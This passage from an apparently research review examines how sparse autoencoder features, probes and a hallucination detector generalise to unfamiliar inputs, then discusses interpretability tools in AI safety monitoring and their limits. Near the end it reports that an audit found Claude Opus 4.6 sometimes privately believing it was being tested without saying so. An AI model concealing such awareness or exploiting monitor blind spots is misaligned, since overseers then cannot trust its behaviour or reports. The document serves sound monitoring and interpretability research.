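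Larger models trained on Java functions showed the same weakness when completing code in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The mismatch was larger for tasks such as bracket matching, which depend on one precise piece of information, than for predictions that many nearby cues support. Friedman and colleagues did not test autoencoders, but autoencoders could have the same weakness. Leaving out a component that contributes little to familiar states adds little to the reconstruction error, so an autoencoder can omit it even if the model needs it on unfamiliar inputs.

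### Probes built on autoencoder features

If dictionary features correspond to real concepts, a probe built on them should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma-2-9B. They fitted one logistic regression to the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and, for comparison, another to the raw hidden state.

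The researchers trained both probes on eight tasks and tested them on 300 changed examples per task. Two tasks, on grammar and logical entailment, used existing sets of harder examples. For three others, the researchers changed the language of the text, and for the last three they altered the spelling or form of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The ordinary probe generalised better overall, but not on every task.

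The feature probes also did slightly worse without any shift, so this result doesn't show that features are especially fragile under shift. Across 113 ordinary datasets, adding feature probes to five standard methods and choosing the best method on validation data slightly lowered performance. Comparing how much each probe's performance drops from familiar to changed examples would isolate the effect of the shift.

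Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations for the probe's failures. The probe may use features that match the label only by coincidence, or it may use relevant features that don't respond to the changed inputs, such as a "living room" feature that responds only to English. To test the first explanation, they had a language model rank the probe's eight features by how relevant their descriptions were. For detecting the phrase "living room", the top feature responded to mentions of living rooms and the bottom one to objects from scientific experiments. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on logical entailment. On a third task, identifying politicians, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight features. Coincidental features therefore explain at most some of the failures.

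The number of signals a probe uses could also affect how well it works on unfamiliar inputs. If a probe gives five signals equal weight and two of them reverse, the other three still produce the right answer. A probe that depends on one signal fails completely if that signal reverses. Ordinary logistic regression can use every coordinate, while the feature probes use only a small selection, which may make them more vulnerable to reversed signals.

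Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* that autoencoder features improve generalisation in image models, which seems to contradict these results. They trained linear classifiers to name the objects in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and tested them on four sets of less familiar pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent.

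| Image model and input to classifier | Ordinary photos | New photos | Sketches | Misleading photos | Artistic images | Average of last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original vector | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 | 67.6 |
| DINOv2, features | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| CLIP, original vector | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 55.8 |
| CLIP, features | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 | 55.4 |
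| ResNet, original vector | 80.1 | 68.6 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 | 32.4 |
| ResNet, features | 78.3 | 66.4 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 |

With DINOv2, the features did better than the original vectors on three of the four unfamiliar sets. But they did almost 9 points worse on artistic images, so their average was lower. Their average was also lower with the other two models. The results support the narrower claim that features can help with some kinds of shift in some models.

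The setups differ in ways that favour the features in the image study. Olson and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the same ImageNet photographs as the classifiers, which they suggest made the classes easier to learn, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used an existing general-purpose autoencoder. The image classifiers also used every feature in the dictionary instead of a small selection. Olson and colleagues lacked the resources to tune the classifiers extensively and acknowledge that tuning might raise the scores of the original vectors.

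### A hallucination detector on new questions

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, built a detector for false answers from 100 autoencoder features in layers 23 to 35 of Gemma-2-9B. They chose features that pushed the model towards a wrong answer and away from the right one:

$$C_i = z_i\, d_i \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{right}}).$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its dictionary direction, and the two $u$ vectors are the unembedding rows for the wrong and right answers. A logistic regression on the selected features then estimates whether an answer is false.

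The researchers trained the detector on 1,440 examples from HaluEval, a collection of true and false answers, and tested it on another 360. They then tested it without retraining on 4,000 examples from TriviaQA, whose questions are more colloquial and cover more topics. The AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.80, which means that in pairs of one true and one false answer, the detector rated the true answer as more suspicious 20 percent of the time, up from 7 percent.

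| Detector | Trained on examples | AUC, HaluEval | AUC, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | Yes | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| HaloScope | Yes | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Token entropy, adjusted for length | No | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| SelfCheckGPT | No | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The trained detectors had probably learned something specific to HaluEval, since the comparison suggests that TriviaQA isn't simply a harder test. All three trained detectors got worse on TriviaQA, while none of the six untrained methods in the study lost more than about 0.03. Semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, improved by 0.09.

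In the HaluEval sample, half of the errors are wrong numbers and half are wrong names or other entities. One of the clearest features is active when the model wrongly gives the year as 1993, and another is active when it confuses pairs such as Tesla and Edison. Features like these help only where the same mistakes recur.

HalluSAE still had the highest AUC on TriviaQA, but its lead over HaloScope, which reads the raw hidden states, shrank from 0.08 on HaluEval to less than 0.02. A developer who saw only the HaluEval results would expect the autoencoder to help much more on new questions than it does.

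### Dead features and the last layer

Some features never activate on any input. These dead features waste part of the dictionary, and Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace many of them to coordinates with a large, nearly constant value. Let $\mu$ be the average hidden state and $w_i$ the encoder's weights for feature $i$. Before any offset, the feature's raw value on a state $x$ is

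$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x-\mu).$$

Only the second term depends on the input. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If $w_i$ has length one, the second term is usually between −2 and 2. A weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate adds 10 to the raw value, so the feature is active on every input, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10, so the feature is active on none.

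Training fixes this slowly because a dead feature receives no signal to change its own weights. The autoencoder's offset can learn to cancel the average, but this takes longer when the average is larger.

Simon and colleagues measure the problem with $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. For an untrained autoencoder, they derive the share of features whose raw value never rises above zero:

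$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi(-C/\gamma).$$

$\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 samples. The formula gives almost no dead features when $\gamma = 1$, about 20 percent when $\gamma = 5$, and 39 percent when $\gamma = 15$. More features are dead if the autoencoder keeps only the few strongest features on each input. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of features that never rose above zero.

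Subtracting the average before encoding prevents most dead features. In AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure, it reduced the initial share of dead features from 98 percent to less than 5 percent. Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders with no dead features on the language models they tested, but they used only one layer from the middle of each model. Dead features therefore probably do not explain the higher feature counts in middle layers.

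The risk is greater in the last layer, where outlier dimensions produce a large average if they usually keep the same sign. Most features in the last-layer autoencoder for Pythia-160m were never active in the evaluation, and outliers could be the reason. Researchers could check this by computing $\gamma$ and retraining the autoencoder with the average subtracted. Until they do, the small rise in active features when words were shuffled is weak evidence that little changed in that layer.

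Subtracting the average only partly solves the problem if the outliers change on unfamiliar inputs. If the coordinate in the example fell from 1,000 to 900, the value of a feature with a weight of 0.01 on it would fall by 1, as much as the other coordinates together typically change it. Many features could shift at once this way, unless training had made their weights on that coordinate very small. In Pythia 12B, many outliers vary with how common the predicted word is. A last-layer feature count could therefore partly reflect the word the model is about to predict, just as coordinate concentration could.

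### Refitting the tools or using their errors

These failures can sometimes be fixed by refitting the tool for each new domain. Refitting may need only a few examples. In one case, 20 Swahili examples removed most of a safety monitor's false alarms. But a probe for failures needs labelled failures from the new domain, and those may not exist until the model has done harm. Refitting an autoencoder needs no labels, but the new dictionary can have different features, so its counts are not directly comparable with the old ones.

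The other response is to treat poor performance as a warning. An autoencoder's reconstruction error can be computed for every input without labels, and Suresh and colleagues found that it rises on unfamiliar text. A monitor could withhold a probe's output whenever the error is higher than on, say, 99 percent of familiar states. For a simplified model, differences between its outputs and the original model's could serve as the warning.

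A large reconstruction error is a reason to distrust the tool, but a small one doesn't show that the tool's answer is correct. In the false-statement example, a dictionary with one direction for falsehood and one for bad writing would reconstruct the state (1, −1) perfectly, yet the probe would still fail.

The two responses work well together because developers can use the warnings to choose which inputs to collect and label for refitting. Researchers could easily test whether the warnings are good enough by sorting a probe's answers by reconstruction error and checking whether mistakes become more common as that error grows.

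Explanations of how a model works need a similar test. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models develop during training, argues that an explanation should still predict behaviour when the proposed mechanism is intact but the shortcuts that could mimic it no longer work. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post by testingthewaters (2026), suggests testing explanations on material such as nonsense text, jailbreaks and invented patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should, at minimum, predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

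### The role of these tools in monitoring

AI companies have become more interested in tools of this kind, even as they have become less hopeful of fully explaining their models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards solving practical problems. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, with the team now favouring work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

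Lindsey considers the problem urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only their text may miss more. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that translate hidden states into text, but Lindsey says these are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

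*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how one such tool works. One copy of a language model learns to describe a hidden state in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the state from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions.

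This design has no fixed dictionary, but it still depends on training data. On an unfamiliar state, the first model can still write a fluent description, and a reader cannot easily tell from the wording whether it is accurate. The reconstruction error offers a partial check, with the same one-sided limits as in a sparse autoencoder. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with other interpretability methods and by changing the prompts.
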